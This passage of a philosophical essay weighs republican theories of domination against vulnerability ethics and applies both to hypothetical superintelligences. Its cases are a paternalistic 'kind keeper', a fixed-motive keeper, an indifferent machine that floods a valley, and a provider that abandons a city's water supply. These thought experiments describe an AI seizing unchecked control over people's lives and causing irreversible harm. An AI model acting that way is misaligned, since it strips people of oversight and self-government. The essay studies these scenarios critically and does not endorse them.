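- The weaker party needs something that the stronger one has.
- The weaker party cannot get it anywhere else.
- The stronger party has discretionary control over it, and so can give it or withhold it as it pleases.

Vrousalis describes people stuck in a deep pit who suffer from mudslides. At first they are vulnerable only to the mud. Then it turns out that someone higher up has a rope he could easily throw down, so their fate depends on whether he is willing to throw it. If they have no other way out, he could demand their houses in exchange. Goodin would call that exploitation, which he explains in a later essay as playing for advantage when that is inappropriate, for instance against people who are no match for you or whose misfortune gives you your advantage.

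If the man throws the rope at once, he exploits nobody, but the people below are exploitable until he does. Like "dominated," "exploitable" describes what a stronger party could do. Under the kind keeper, all four conditions would hold for everything people live on. The keeper could demand almost anything in return for these things, even though it might never ask for anything.

Discretionary control closely resembles what republicans call arbitrary power. People who depend on something another person may withhold have to consider that person's wishes, as the slaves of a lenient master do in Pettit's account. Goodin's full list is even closer to Frank Lovett's 2010 account of domination. Lovett's dependence roughly corresponds to Goodin's need and lack of alternatives, both theorists mention unequal power, and Lovett's arbitrary power corresponds to Goodin's discretion.

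Goodin used the idea to defend the welfare state. In *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State* (1985), he argued that politicians who called for more self-reliance were really asking people to rely on their families. A family necessarily has discretion over the help it gives, while an official who administers a legal right to a benefit need not have any. Depending on the state is therefore less objectionable than depending just as heavily on relatives. In another article, *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985), he argued that the welfare state, unlike more individualised kinds of help, can meet the criteria for a morally acceptable dependency.

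A superintelligence might be bound by rules, as an official is. If it had to feed everyone under a code it could not alter, it would have no discretion, so Goodin's last condition would not be met. For Pettit, it would still matter who controlled the code. Here Goodin seems closer to Lovett's earlier view that reliable rules prevent domination no matter who writes them. Vrousalis gives a different reason to doubt that discretion is necessary. He points out that someone might be forced to exploit another person and would then have no discretion to stop.

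It is also unclear how strongly Goodin can object to dependence that nobody will ever exploit. If consequences are what matter, exploitable dependence is bad mainly because people tend to exploit it, so the objection should weaken as exploitation becomes less likely. Pettit's objection to having a master does not weaken in this way. Goodin could reply that a consequentialist may count being exploitable as bad in itself, but he would then need a reason to do so, and the obvious reason is the republican one.

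### How giving someone charge of others makes them vulnerable

The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker thinks that Goodin assumes what he should explain. Dodds, who accepts most of her criticism, explains it by distinguishing vulnerability in principle from dependency in fact. I could in principle help a great many people in need, but this does not tell me which of them I must help. Goodin's principle gives a definite answer about a child and its parents, or about Ann and Ben, because in these cases one person already depends on another. Walker concludes that the existing relationship already determines who is responsible, and that the principle adds nothing.

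The passenger on the plane partly answers this. She had no relationship with the cardiologist until she stopped breathing, yet under the principle the cardiologist still has a duty to her, because the cardiologist can help. But the cardiologist is easy to identify because there are few people on a plane. In a famine, millions of people could each help a little, and none of them is clearly the one who must. Goodin answers that people may be responsible as a group, and that the group should set up something like a welfare state to do the work. This is sensible, but somebody then has to divide up the work, and Walker's further criticism is about what happens when they do.

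Goodin argues that a person's vulnerability creates responsibility in others, and Walker argues that giving someone responsibility for a person also makes that person vulnerable to them. Infants would depend on somebody in any society, but they are especially vulnerable to their own parents' moods and failings because their society puts parents in charge and discourages everyone else from interfering. Dodds adds that this arrangement can make bad parenting more harmful, because a parent who keeps a child away from other adults makes the child even more dependent.

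Goodin remarks that society chooses who cares for an infant, but the carer's duty comes from the child's helplessness. This is a fair account of the duty's source, but it leaves a serious gap because it does not answer Walker's point about where much of the vulnerability comes from. Suppose a government put a superintelligence in charge of the food supply and let every farm close. People would become vulnerable to the machine, and it would acquire very strong duties to them. Someone who looked only at those duties might overlook that the decision to create the dependence also needs justifying, and that the people who made it are accountable for it.

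### The carer's side

The philosopher Eva Kittay builds on Goodin's theory but thinks he neglects the person who has the duty. His principle takes account of how much a carer can do, but not of what she loses by doing it. Someone who gives up her job to look after a disabled relative may have no income, and she will need help herself if she falls ill. Dodds reports that Kittay regards this as a matter of justice, because a society that relies on people to do such work, as every society does, owes them support.

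Kittay also asks how the carer came to be in that position. Goodin regards this as irrelevant, but she thinks slavery shows that he is wrong. In the novel *Jubilee*, a house slave named Jim is with his young master at the front when the master is mortally wounded. Jim decides to take him home to die, and then to leave. Kittay finds it bizarre that, on Goodin's principle, Jim has a duty to look after a man who depends on him completely, even if this means losing his chance to escape.

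Goodin replies that people are vulnerable to their own actions as well as to other people's, and that a slave's duty to himself may outweigh his duty to his master. Kittay answers that parents of young children often have to put the children's needs before their own. If a dying master is as helpless as a child, Goodin must explain why the slave may put himself first, and Kittay thinks the only explanation is that the relationship is thoroughly coercive and unjust. She concludes that the master's need remains, and perhaps somebody should meet it, but the slave has no duty to do so as his slave. Lisa Tessman, whose book Kittay is discussing, thinks the slave has two real duties and cannot fulfil both.

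Kittay's conclusion that Jim has no duty to care for his master is more convincing than one of her arguments for it. She says that slavery takes over a person's agency, leaving no agent in the slave's position to have the duty. But Jim plainly weighs what to do and does it. Her better argument is that the master forced Jim into this position and cannot base a claim on having done so. If this is right, people who forced a superintelligence to serve them, supposing it could be wronged, might have no claim to its care once they came to depend on it, though children born later, who had forced nobody, would still have one.

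### Source or signal

Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds raise the more basic question of whether vulnerability creates duties at all. They find it more plausible that vulnerability is only a sign of duties that come from something else, such as need or the wrongness of harm, although they do not argue for this in their introduction. Sample's criticism of Goodin suggests one argument. She says people are vulnerable because their basic needs are not met or because they have suffered injustice, so we need to know what human beings require for a good life before we can learn anything from their vulnerability.

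Being able to set back someone's interests does not by itself create a duty, as games show. Formosa observes that a game is interesting only if you are vulnerable to losing it. A chess player's hopes of winning depend on her opponent's choices, but her opponent has no duty to protect them. Whether there is a duty also depends on the kind of interest at stake, which Goodin partly accepts when he puts vital interests first.

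But need does not fully explain the duty either. The passenger who has stopped breathing needs the same thing from everyone on the plane, so her need alone cannot explain why the cardiologist has to help before the philosopher does. The best view may be that need largely settles what someone should receive, and vulnerability helps to settle who should provide it. On that view, it matters less whether we call vulnerability a source or a signal of duty. The kind keeper would have a duty to go on feeding people because they need food, and the duty would fall on the keeper in particular because those people could get food from nobody else.

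Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds also worry that Goodin invites paternalism, which is interfering with people for what the interferer judges to be their own good. He concentrates on protecting people from harm and gives too little attention to helping them run their own lives. A keeper that locked everyone safely indoors might satisfy a duty to protect them. Goodin could count running one's own life among the interests the keeper must protect, and on most views of people's interests he should. But the keeper would still decide how much weight to give that interest against the others.

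### Holding something of another's life

A theory can make vulnerability central without basing duties on consequences. In Formosa's Kantian version, duties come from respect for people as rational agents. Vulnerability affects what that respect requires, because people can lose the capacities that make them rational agents, or never develop them. If Mary is much easier to deceive than Michael, Goodin's principle seems to give us a stronger duty towards Mary. Formosa says that we have a duty not to deceive either of them, and that their different degrees of vulnerability do not affect this duty. The difference may affect how much care we have to take to fulfil it.

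The Danish philosopher and theologian K. E. Løgstrup had gone further than Goodin in *The Ethical Demand* (1956). He thought that whenever we deal with another person, we hold something of that person's life in our hands. It may be as little as a passing mood that we can lift or spoil, or enough to decide whether the person's life goes well. People ordinarily meet one another with trust, and trusting someone puts them partly in that person's power. This power creates a demand to take care of whatever in the other's life depends on us.

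Løgstrup called the demand silent because it is not the same as what the other person asks for. Someone may ask for a thing that would ruin him, so we have to work out for ourselves what would be best for him. Løgstrup saw the danger that this could seem to invite a kind keeper to take over. He insisted that anyone who tries to judge what is best for another must also be willing to let him remain sovereign in his own world, and that we may not relieve other people of responsibility for their own lives.

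Unlike Goodin, Løgstrup does not need to calculate who can do most. The philosopher on the plane holds something of the passenger's life in his hands even if he can only comfort her, and the demand falls on him as fully as on the cardiologist. Løgstrup's account is therefore a poor guide to dividing up the work of a rescue, but perhaps a better guide to what it is like to have someone depend on you.

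A keeper would hold the whole of everybody's life in its hands, and if it could recognize such a demand, it would have to care for people without becoming their master. But Løgstrup also held that the person whose life is at stake has no right to make the demand himself. People under a keeper that ignored the demand could say it had failed them, but on his account they could not claim its care as a right. Republicans would find this intolerable because they want the weaker party to be able to insist on such care.

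## Vulnerability as the condition of all human beings

Goodin treats vulnerability as a relation, so he always asks who is vulnerable to whom. The American legal theorist Martha Albertson Fineman thinks that people are vulnerable even when no one threatens them, because their bodies go hungry, fall ill, age and die. If she is right, living at a superintelligence's mercy may be one more form of a condition everyone already shares, and it becomes harder to say what would be wrong with living that way.

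### The vulnerable subject

Fineman criticizes American law for assuming that the citizen is an adult who supports himself, makes his own bargains and mainly wants the government to leave him alone. Few people fit this description for long. Everybody starts life as an infant, most people are seriously ill at some point, and many who reach old age need help again. González Bellene's *Vulnerabilidad, sujeto y arquitectura institucional* surveys Fineman's work up to her 2025 book. By its account, Fineman thinks that because lawmakers have the self-sufficient adult in mind, they treat everyone else as an exception and leave families to look after them. In practice, this means that women do the work for little or no pay.

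Fineman, in *Understanding the Duty to Care*, proposes replacing this citizen with a "vulnerable subject" and reasoning from the facts of the human body instead of from ideals such as liberty and independence. She holds that vulnerability is constant while dependence comes and goes. A healthy woman of thirty with a good job does not depend on anyone in the way that her baby depends on her, but she is still vulnerable because she could break her back tomorrow. She would then depend on others until she recovered, and she would remain vulnerable afterward.

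Families, schools, hospitals, employers and banks can give people the resources to cope with misfortune and recover from it, which Fineman calls resilience, though nothing can make people invulnerable. Suppose two men each break a leg. One has sick pay and a health service and is back at work by the summer, while the other has neither and loses his flat. They were equally vulnerable to injury, and their outcomes differ mostly because of the institutions around them. Because people made these institutions and the law upholds them, Fineman holds the state responsible for how well they work. She prefers to speak of this responsibility rather than of an individual's right to care.

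She does not object to unequal relationships as such. In her view, parents and children, doctors and patients, and employers and employees are necessarily unequal because their needs and functions differ. She asks how to divide power, responsibility, benefits and burdens justly between them. A republican would add that the weaker party must have some check on the stronger one.

In her latest work, Fineman also counts indifference as a way of doing harm. According to González Bellene, Fineman draws on a psychological experiment in which mothers let their faces go blank while interacting with their children. The children became distressed, although nobody had done anything to them. Fineman thinks that citizens suffer similarly when institutions fail to respond to their needs, and that a state that leaves families to struggle has made a choice and must answer for it.

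Other philosophers also treat vulnerability as part of being human, but for different reasons. Alasdair MacIntyre thinks moral philosophers have exaggerated the role of reason and forgotten that people are animals, who need virtues for acknowledging their dependence as well as for thinking for themselves. Martha Nussbaum thinks human dignity is the dignity of a certain kind of needy, mortal animal, so a being that was neither mortal nor vulnerable could not have it. Judith Butler emphasises that having a body exposes a person to other people, who may respond with violence or with love, and that poverty and war expose some people far more than others.

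### A condition that singles nobody out

If everyone is vulnerable, the word seems useless for deciding whom to help first. This objection comes mainly from medical ethics, where committees have to decide which patients need extra protection before researchers may experiment on them. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) traces the problem back to the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from 1979. The report required informed consent from everybody, but it also named groups that needed special attention, such as racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people in institutions. Later writers added more groups until nearly everyone belonged to one, which made the label too broad to guide anybody.

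It could also hurt the people it was supposed to protect. Committees sometimes excluded children, pregnant women or the elderly from trials, so doctors knew less about how to treat them.

Fineman avoids dividing people into vulnerable groups and others because such labels carry a stigma and leave out anyone who belongs to no recognised group. An American employer, for example, may dismiss a worker for almost any reason that is not discriminatory. Her reply to the objection is that vulnerability is universal but resilience is particular, so a state can still look for the least resilient people. González Bellene thinks this answers much of the criticism, because Fineman never claimed that everyone was equally badly off.

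I would be too quick, however, to stop there, because a state also needs to know why someone lacks resilience.

In *Vulnerability*, Catriona Mackenzie criticizes Fineman for giving too much weight to bodily causes of vulnerability, such as illness and ageing. A woman with a violent husband, for example, is in danger mainly because of him and because the law does so little to stop him.

Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds therefore distinguish three sources of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from being human. Anyone who goes without water for long enough, for example, becomes thirsty and then ill. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. Someone who has just lost his job may soon find another if his skills are in demand, or he may go on to lose his home, his marriage and his health. Pathogenic vulnerability is a kind of situational vulnerability that comes from abuse or injustice,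 or from help that makes things worse. For instance, a carer may abuse a person with a cognitive disability who depends on their care.

They also distinguish dispositional from occurrent vulnerability. All fertile women are dispositionally vulnerable to dangerous complications in childbirth, because these could happen to them. A pregnant woman in poor health who lives far from a hospital may be occurrently vulnerable, meaning the danger is now real enough to require action.

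Mackenzie applies these categories to an imaginary asylum seeker, Ali. He has fled persecution and lost touch with his family, and the country where he sought refuge has locked him up in a detention centre. He does not know what will happen to him. Most of his vulnerability is situational, and much of it is pathogenic, because both the persecution and the detention are unjust. If he is already mentally ill, his vulnerability to mental illness is occurrent. If not, it is dispositional, and the detention is making it worse. Ali is also vulnerable because he is human, but saying only that would leave out nearly everything that matters about his case.

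"Vulnerability" may cover two concepts rather than one. Everyone can starve because human bodies need food, but some people's circumstances put them at higher risk of starving. This ambiguity causes few practical problems as long as people make clear which of the two they mean.

The distinction between states of vulnerability also applies to people who are well looked after. A vaccine may remove a vulnerability for good, but a benefit for single mothers may prevent hardship only until the next payment is due. If nothing guarantees that payment, the mothers remain dispositionally vulnerable even in a month when they have everything they need. People who depended on a kind superintelligence would be in the same position for food, medicine and everything else.

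### More of the same, or something new

Depending on a superintelligence would arguably continue the ordinary human condition. Hardly anyone in a modern city could feed herself for a year. A city dweller relies on farmers, lorry drivers, engineers and many others she will never meet, and she usually does not feel oppressed by this. Fineman would say she has lived within institutions since birth and could not have survived outside them. A superintelligence that took over the food supply might look like one more institution, and perhaps a better one.

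Susan Dodds's definition of dependence, also in *Vulnerability*, suggests otherwise. She reserves the word for vulnerability that requires the support of one or more specific people. A woman who lives alone, loses her job and cannot pay the rent is vulnerable to homelessness. If she can claim public housing, she does not have to depend on anyone in particular. But if the authorities find her ineligible, she may have to rely on a friend with a spare room, or on somebody willing to argue her case. Good institutions therefore supply what people need and also spare them from having to get it from a particular person.

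A city dweller is vulnerable to a failure of the food supply, but she can change shops if a grocer takes a dislike to her. Under a superintelligent keeper, she and everyone else would have no one else to turn to. All human beings would be dependent, in Dodds's strict sense, on the same party for their whole lives. Fineman says that dependence comes and goes, but under a keeper it would be as constant as vulnerability.

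A superintelligence would also lack the human vulnerability that Fineman describes. Her theory appeals partly because it reminds comfortable people that they are vulnerable too, and so encourages solidarity. A minister who cuts a hospital's budget, for example, may need that hospital one day. A superintelligence might have weaknesses of its own, but it would not grow old or need nursing, so it could not have this reason for treating people well.

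Dodds takes the infant as the clearest case of human dependence and divides its dependence into six domains. The table extends these domains to a healthy adult under a keeper, which makes the comparison more exact. Some entries follow from the description of a keeper, and others are conjecture.

| Domain | Why an infant depends on others | A healthy adult under a keeper | Status of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
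| Physical | It will suffer or die without an attentive carer. | She can feed and wash herself, but the food and water come from the keeper. | Follows from the description |
| Cognitive | It cannot make sense of the world or work out how to get what it needs. | She understands daily life, but perhaps not how the keeper supplies it or why it decides as it does. | Conjecture, though a likely one |
| Emotional | It needs stable and loving relationships to develop its feelings. | She still has family and friends. She might come to prefer the keeper's company. | Conjecture |
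| Social | It cannot demand recognition, so others must interpret its needs and make its claims. | She can state her claims, but whether they have any effect is up to the keeper. | Follows from the description |
| Legal | Others must represent it and defend its legal status. | Courts may still sit, but nobody can enforce a judgment against the keeper. | Follows from the description |
| Autonomy | It has yet to learn how to direct its own life, and needs help to learn. | She has learned already, but may lose the skill if she seldom uses it. Her children may never acquire it. | Conjecture |

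The adult would be most like an infant in the physical, social and legal domains, but for different reasons. An infant depends on others because its abilities have not developed. The adult's abilities might be perfectly good, but she would have little use for them in her situation.

In this respect she would be more like the women Dodds describes in countries that never grant women full legal independence. Such a woman may be as capable as her brother, but if she cannot earn a living or live safely without a man's protection, she has to rely on her father, her husband or a guardian. Dodds regards this as pathogenic vulnerability because it comes from denying the woman a status she ought to have. It exposes her to violence and exploitation, and if it also keeps her from an education, it can stunt the abilities she would need to live without a guardian.

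But infants grow up, and a legislature can change the law on guardianship. Total dependence on a superintelligence would combine the infant's need with the ward's lack of standing, both of which are familiar. It would still be new, because the people who depended on it could expect neither kind of release.

In this taxonomy, most of the new vulnerability would be situational, since human bodies would be no frailer than before. It would be pathogenic if people had built the machine to protect themselves from disease and war but could no longer protect themselves from the machine, because their attempt to reduce their vulnerability would have created a new one. Mackenzie also lists social domination among the causes of pathogenic vulnerability. Anyone who condemns a well-behaved superintelligence on that ground is making the republican objection rather than a separate one based on vulnerability.

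### Control, and vulnerability worth having

The philosopher Joel Anderson comes closer to the republicans by defining vulnerability as a lack of effective control. In his chapter of *Vulnerability*, a person is vulnerable to the extent that she cannot prevent events that would undermine what she takes to be important. Her vulnerability depends on the balance of power between her and the forces that might affect her. It increases if those forces grow stronger, if their effects become more probable, or if she grows weaker.

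A superintelligence could make people more vulnerable in some respects and less in others. Its arrival would make them more vulnerable even if they stayed as healthy and clever as before, and they would become more so as they forgot how to farm or perform surgery. But Anderson also counts how probable the bad effects are, so a dependably kind superintelligence would reduce people's vulnerability in other respects. Cancer and famine, for example, might almost disappear. On his definition, people might be safer than ever from everything except the superintelligence, over which they would have no control. Vulnerability in Anderson's sense also doesn't require domination, since villagers who rely on rain are vulnerable even though nobody dominates them.

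Because his definition depends on what a person herself considers important, she can become less vulnerable by ceasing to care about something. If people under a keeper gradually lost interest in governing themselves, they would no longer count as vulnerable to losing self-government, which seems the wrong result.

Anderson mainly aims to show that reducing vulnerability does not always make people more autonomous. He thinks of autonomy as a set of skills, such as working out what one wants, finding a way to get it, sticking to the plan and occasionally asking whether the plan is still worth pursuing. People learn these skills from others, and they can exercise some of them only in activities where the participants trust each other to have them.

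At Anderson's college, students sat their final examinations unsupervised and could take the paper to a café or the library if they signed a pledge not to cheat. He remembers this as liberating, because the college was treating him as someone who could restrain himself. It was also risky, because the college could expel students it caught cheating. An invigilator would have given students less opportunity to cheat, but also less opportunity to show that they could be trusted. Close friendship also involves risk, because people cannot talk honestly about themselves without the possibility of being badly hurt.

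But some vulnerability is what Anderson calls surplus, meaning that it exceeds what the accompanying gain in autonomy requires. He adapts the term from Herbert Marcuse, who thought civilised life required some repression but societies imposed more. Suppose a group speaking fluent German excludes a learner. This may be defensible if they would otherwise lose a kind of conversation they value. If they are only fussing about grammar, the learner's exposure to exclusion is surplus. Anderson concedes that people will disagree about such cases, partly because a beginner may be unable to appreciate what the fluent speakers would lose.

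Depending on a keeper for food looks like surplus vulnerability, because nobody becomes more autonomous by having one supplier instead of several. Learning from the keeper could be different, because a pupil has to show a good teacher what she does not know. But Anderson also argues that proper self-respect requires people to stay open to correction by others whom they could in principle correct in turn. People might rarely or never be able to correct a superintelligence, so even its most patient teaching could lack the mutual correction that an argument with a friend provides.

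A keeper might make the opposite mistake by trying to remove every vulnerability it could find. It would supervise every examination and warn people off any friend who might disappoint them. People would suffer less, but they would also lose many chances to learn to run their own lives.

### Protection as a reason to take control

Critics of vulnerability ethics worry about this kind of protection even when human beings provide it. If one person's weakness gives another a duty to protect her, it may also give him an excuse to take charge of her. Mackenzie cites Australia's 2007 emergency law for the Northern Territory. The government invoked the vulnerability of children in remote indigenous communities to justify coercive measures there. González Bellene takes an older example from Fineman, the US Supreme Court's 1908 decision in *Muller v. Oregon*. The judges wanted to protect women from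 abuses at work and described them as weak and dependent. Others later used the decision to justify restricting women's hours and pay.

Fineman's universal account gives some protection against this, since a government that regards everyone as vulnerable has less excuse for treating one group as incompetent. But a superintelligence could treat all of humanity as its wards without singling out any group.

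Mackenzie therefore draws on the political theorist Marion Smiley to distinguish acceptable protection from paternalism. Smiley considers protective rules acceptable if they have enough public support to count as self-imposed, apply to everyone, create conditions in which people can exercise their freedom, and come from publicly accountable officials. A seat belt law can meet all these conditions. Suppose a keeper banned human drivers because they killed too many people. The ban would apply to everyone, and it might be popular and even make travel easier. But it would fail the condition of accountability, as would everything else the keeper did. Smiley thinks the worst feature of paternalism is the domination and inequality it expresses, so she and the republicans agree on this point too.

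Mackenzie's fuller reply to the charge of paternalism relies on relational autonomy. On this view, autonomy is both the capacity to lead one's own life and the status of being recognised by others as able to do so. People develop the capacity with the help of parents, teachers, friends and laws, and bad treatment can destroy it. An employee whose boss and colleagues racially abuse him every day may struggle to keep trusting his own judgement at work. People can therefore need others and still be autonomous, and much of what protects them also helps them run their own lives.

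Protection should therefore aim at autonomy wherever possible. Feeling powerless is one of the worst things about being vulnerable, and a protector who adds to that feeling has partly failed. Mackenzie recognises that some people have such severe cognitive impairments that care must concentrate on meeting their needs. Others lose their judgement for a while, as in a serious depression, and someone may have to decide for them, but that person should also try to restore their ability to decide. Anyone who wants a superintelligence to care for people as a mother does would have to explain when it would let them become independent.

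Relational autonomy also explains why contentment is not enough. People who have few opportunities often adapt their wishes to what they can get. Mackenzie's example is a child from a poor household where nobody values formal learning, who may have little idea of what an education could offer him. People born under a keeper might likewise never think to want a say in how it ran the world. Mackenzie also cares whether people have an adequate range of significant options, and a choice of ten thousand films would not make up for having no influence over anything important.

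Mackenzie's account is a good answer to the claim that vulnerability ethics must lead to paternalism, but it leaves a gap in the case of a superintelligent keeper. The keeper could support people's autonomy in every way she describes, by teaching them to think for themselves, offering them significant options and treating them with respect, and still be able to stop at any time. To object to that, she would have to say, as republicans already do, that people need secure recognition, which nobody can withdraw at will.

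Mackenzie criticizes Fineman for setting vulnerability against autonomy. Fineman associates autonomy with politicians who tell the poor to look after themselves and who regard public help as an attack on freedom. Mackenzie shares her dislike of this rhetoric, but points out that it relies on a libertarian idea of autonomy, which people can reject and still value running their own lives. Fineman sometimes agrees, and in one passage she calls autonomy desirable and says that nobody can attain it without substantial help from society. But she does not develop the thought, and González Bellene finds that she still largely ignores the literature on relational autonomy. He adds that she argues mainly about what people are like, while liberals can reply that the law should help to create autonomous citizens.

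According to González Bellene, Fineman's 2025 book insists on the urgency of state action and speaks of standardising people's conduct, expectations and aspirations. His more serious worry is that a government could use such ideas to justify authoritarian rule in the name of protection, or to promote the ways of life it considered best. He does not accuse Fineman of wanting this, but he objects that she gives the state the job of solving the problem she identifies and says too little about how citizens who disagree are to decide on the solution together.

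In partial defence, Fineman writes that a democratic state is better placed than markets, religions or corporations to make the rules for these institutions. But vulnerability alone does not explain why the state should be democratic. If institutions are legitimate because they respond well to human needs, then a superintelligence that responded better than any parliament would have the stronger claim to rule. To resist this conclusion, Fineman needs the further premise that people are entitled to a share in governing themselves even when someone else would look after them better.

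## What each account says about four kinds of superintelligence

The kind keeper is the hardest of the four cases for vulnerability ethics because everyone who depends on it gets what they need. Suppose it has fed, housed and healed people for two hundred years, and a woman who lives under it still feels she has a complaint. She would have to say what the complaint is, whom it is against, and whether two hundred years of good treatment has done anything to answer it.

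### The kind keeper

A republican could tell her that she has a complaint even if the keeper treats her well, because it can interfere at will in where she lives, whom she sees and what she reads. Her complaint is against the keeper if a machine can be answerable for anything, and otherwise against whoever could have limited its power.

Goodin's principle gives her much less ground for complaint, because the keeper has a duty to protect her and does so. Similarly, a debtor who always pays on time does not wrong his creditor, even if he is strong enough to refuse.

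Not all critics of unequal power would agree with the republicans here. Kolodny objects to being inferior to another person, but he thinks this inferiority depends partly on how the two parties behave and feel. Pettit illustrates the difference with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald had only good intentions toward Nora and regretted the power that the law gave him over her, she would not be his inferior in Kolodny's sense, but he would still dominate her. Kolodny also thinks that only a natural person can rank above another, so no machine could make anybody its inferior.

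Vulnerability ethicists can say that the keeper has done its duty, but also that nobody should have made the woman so dependent. They can call her dependence itself a pathogenic vulnerability, meaning one caused by abuse, injustice or help that makes things worse.

This answer works well if the dependence came about unjustly. Suppose a company switched the keeper on without asking anyone, then bought up farms until nobody could live without it. People would have a complaint against the company however well the keeper fed them. But suppose humanity debated the matter for thirty years, understood that the decision was irreversible, and voted for the keeper unanimously. Republicans would still object, because someone who freely sells himself into slavery still has a master. But an injustice in the history is much harder to find in this case. People born later did not vote, but no child chooses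 whom to depend on, so this alone cannot make their dependence unjust.

Vulnerability ethicists could also say that the protection had backfired if people had forgotten how to farm and no longer trusted their own judgement. A conscientious keeper might prevent this by teaching every child to farm, perform surgery and argue with it. People with these skills might no longer depend on the keeper, but it could still stop them from doing anything it disliked.

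The remaining possibility is that the relationship is unjust regardless of how it began or how it affects people. That may well be true, but the obvious reason is that one party has unchecked power over the other, which is the republican account's reason. Calling the dependence pathogenic therefore supports a complaint against many kind keepers, and especially against their makers, but not against every kind keeper.

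### The fixed keeper

The fixed keeper's makers built it never to want to harm people. Sparrow doubts that a machine with such limits would be a genuine agent, and if it were not an agent, it could not dominate anybody. Pettit requires much less of an agent, only that it represent its surroundings and reliably achieve some goal as they change. Some agents make new plans as they go, like a local council trying to reduce dangers to the public. Others choose from a fixed stock of plans, like the council's beach lifesavers, who have one plan for a swimmer with cramp and another for a swimmer carried out by the current. Pettit thinks even the lifesavers would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A superintelligence with fixed motives would be far more flexible than the lifesavers, so it should count as an agent too.

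The lifesavers also show why people might object to a fixed keeper. Because they want everyone to be safe, they might ban an old man from the sea he has swum in all his life. A keeper that never wanted to harm anyone might likewise forbid mountaineering. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit described interference that imposes someone else's view of your interests as "an exemplar of domination". People would have this complaint against both the keeper and the designers who chose its motives. The keeper could not answer it by treating them well, because they object to its idea of good treatment.

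The designers could avoid the republican complaint by building a machine that also never wanted to overrule people. If it always obeyed people or left them alone, they would in effect control it, and republicans would have little to object to. But the machine would then be a very capable servant rather than a keeper, and people would have to worry about who gave it orders.

Vulnerability ethicists would worry more about the fixed keeper's mistakes and breakdowns than about its motives. It might misjudge a vaccine, or a solar storm might disable it when nobody else knew how to run the hospitals. Vrousalis distinguishes absolute from relational vulnerability. People are absolutely vulnerable if they run a substantial risk of a significant loss, whether or not anyone has power over them, like villagers living beside an active volcano. They are relationally vulnerable if they are exposed to someone's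 power, like the people in the pit whose fate depends on the man with the rope. Nobody under the fixed keeper would need to fear its malice, but everyone would be absolutely vulnerable to its failure. Even after years of good service, they would have a complaint against designers who had left them nothing to fall back on if the keeper broke down.

### The indifferent power

If an indifferent superintelligence floods a valley because its project needs a reservoir, the republican judgment about domination depends on whether it knew that people lived there.

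Suppose a superintelligence knew that its actions could harm people and did not care. Pettit counts the power to act "with negligent indifference" to people's interests as one way that one party may dominate another. On his account, the superintelligence would dominate the people in a valley if it could flood their homes whenever it liked, even if it never did.

Now suppose that the machine understands rock, rainfall and concrete in great detail but doesn't know that people exist. It then lacks the awareness that Pettit requires for domination, so it has not dominated the people it floods, even though the same people lose the same homes. Pettit wouldn't even count the flood as interference, because he rejects the view of some philosophers, such as Philippe Van Parijs, that an agent can interfere without knowing it.

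In vulnerability ethics, people can be vulnerable to the machine even if it knows nothing. Armstrong (2017), in *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability*, calls something vulnerable if it would suffer harm or damage in certain circumstances. He compares vulnerability to weight, which, unlike mass, depends on a body's surroundings. A woman in the valley became vulnerable to the machine when it arrived, though her body did not change, just as an astronaut becomes heavier on returning from the moon. Armstrong also wants the concept to cover groups, institutions and ecosystems, so the valley's river and its school could be vulnerable too.

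Armstrong quotes Goodin as saying that vulnerability implies "some agent (actual or metaphorical) capable" of causing the harm. A machine that knows nothing about people might be a metaphorical agent, but such an agent cannot have duties. The people in the valley would therefore have to complain to someone else, such as the engineers who never taught the machine about people, or a government that could have moved them to safety.

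Republicans can accept part of this. *How exploiters dominate* (Vrousalis 2019) describes someone standing under a boulder that is likely to fall on her. She is vulnerable to the boulder even if nobody else is there. If someone else controls the boulder with a button, or controls the first aid kit, she is also vulnerable to that person. An engineer who could divert the machine by pressing a key would have similar power over the valley, and if nobody checked that power, republicans would call it domination. If no engineer could stop the machine, republicans might still blame its makers for building it or the government for failing to protect people, but they would not count the flood itself as domination.

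An indifferent superintelligence may happen to leave people alone, but it does not treat them well. If it decides to put its reservoir somewhere other than the valley where they live, they have only been lucky. On the republican account, a machine that knows about them still dominates them as much as it did before that decision, and on the vulnerability account, anyone who can protect them from it still has a reason to do so.

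### The withdrawing provider

Suppose a superintelligence runs the desalination plant that supplies all of a city's water. It becomes interested in another project and stops servicing the pumps, and over the following year the water runs out.

The machine has not obviously interfered with anybody. Pettit's example of the pharmacist who refuses to sell a medicine suggests that turning off the water could count as interference. Neglect is harder to count as interference, because the machine only let the pumps wear out, as it might have done if nobody had lived there. Goodin does not have this difficulty, because he sees no important moral difference between killing dependants and letting them die. In his view, the machine failed in its duty to keep the water running, or at least to give the city enough notice to find another supply.

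Republicans can reply that the trouble began much earlier. For years people had no other source of water and nowhere else to go, and the machine could let them die of thirst whenever it lost interest. Republicans can say that dependence with no exit is itself a mark of domination. Lovett's definition supports them, because it says that domination increases with a person's dependence on the relationship. Even Kolodny, who rejects the republican theory, thinks that inequalities of power are less objectionable if people can easily escape them. Pettit reports that Kolodny regards state power as a problem partly because nobody can escape the jurisdiction of every state.

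This is a good reply to the claim that republicans cannot object to a provider until it uses force. It also explains why people might flatter the provider and worry about boring it. But republicans would have the same complaint about an equally powerful provider that never let the water run out, so they need something besides domination to explain why the provider that lets the city die is worse.

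Suppose the provider sends itself to another star and cannot come back. It no longer has any power over the city, so it no longer dominates the inhabitants, but they are dying of thirst. Republicans could still object on their behalf. Pettit wants the state to give people the resources they need to exercise their basic liberties, even if nature or a new technology deprived them, so the inhabitants would have a complaint against any government that could send water and did not. On Goodin's principle, the provider's failure is at its worst at this point, and anyone else who can bring water has a duty to bring it.

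### The verdicts compared

The table treats the indifferent power as two cases, because the republican verdict changes with what it knows.

| Case | Domination: the complaint, and against whom | Vulnerability: the complaint, and against whom | Does good treatment answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind keeper | It can interfere at will in everything important. Against the keeper, and anyone who could limit its power. | The dependence may have an unjust origin or weaken people's abilities. Mainly against its makers. | Domination: no. Vulnerability: largely, unless its origin was unjust. |
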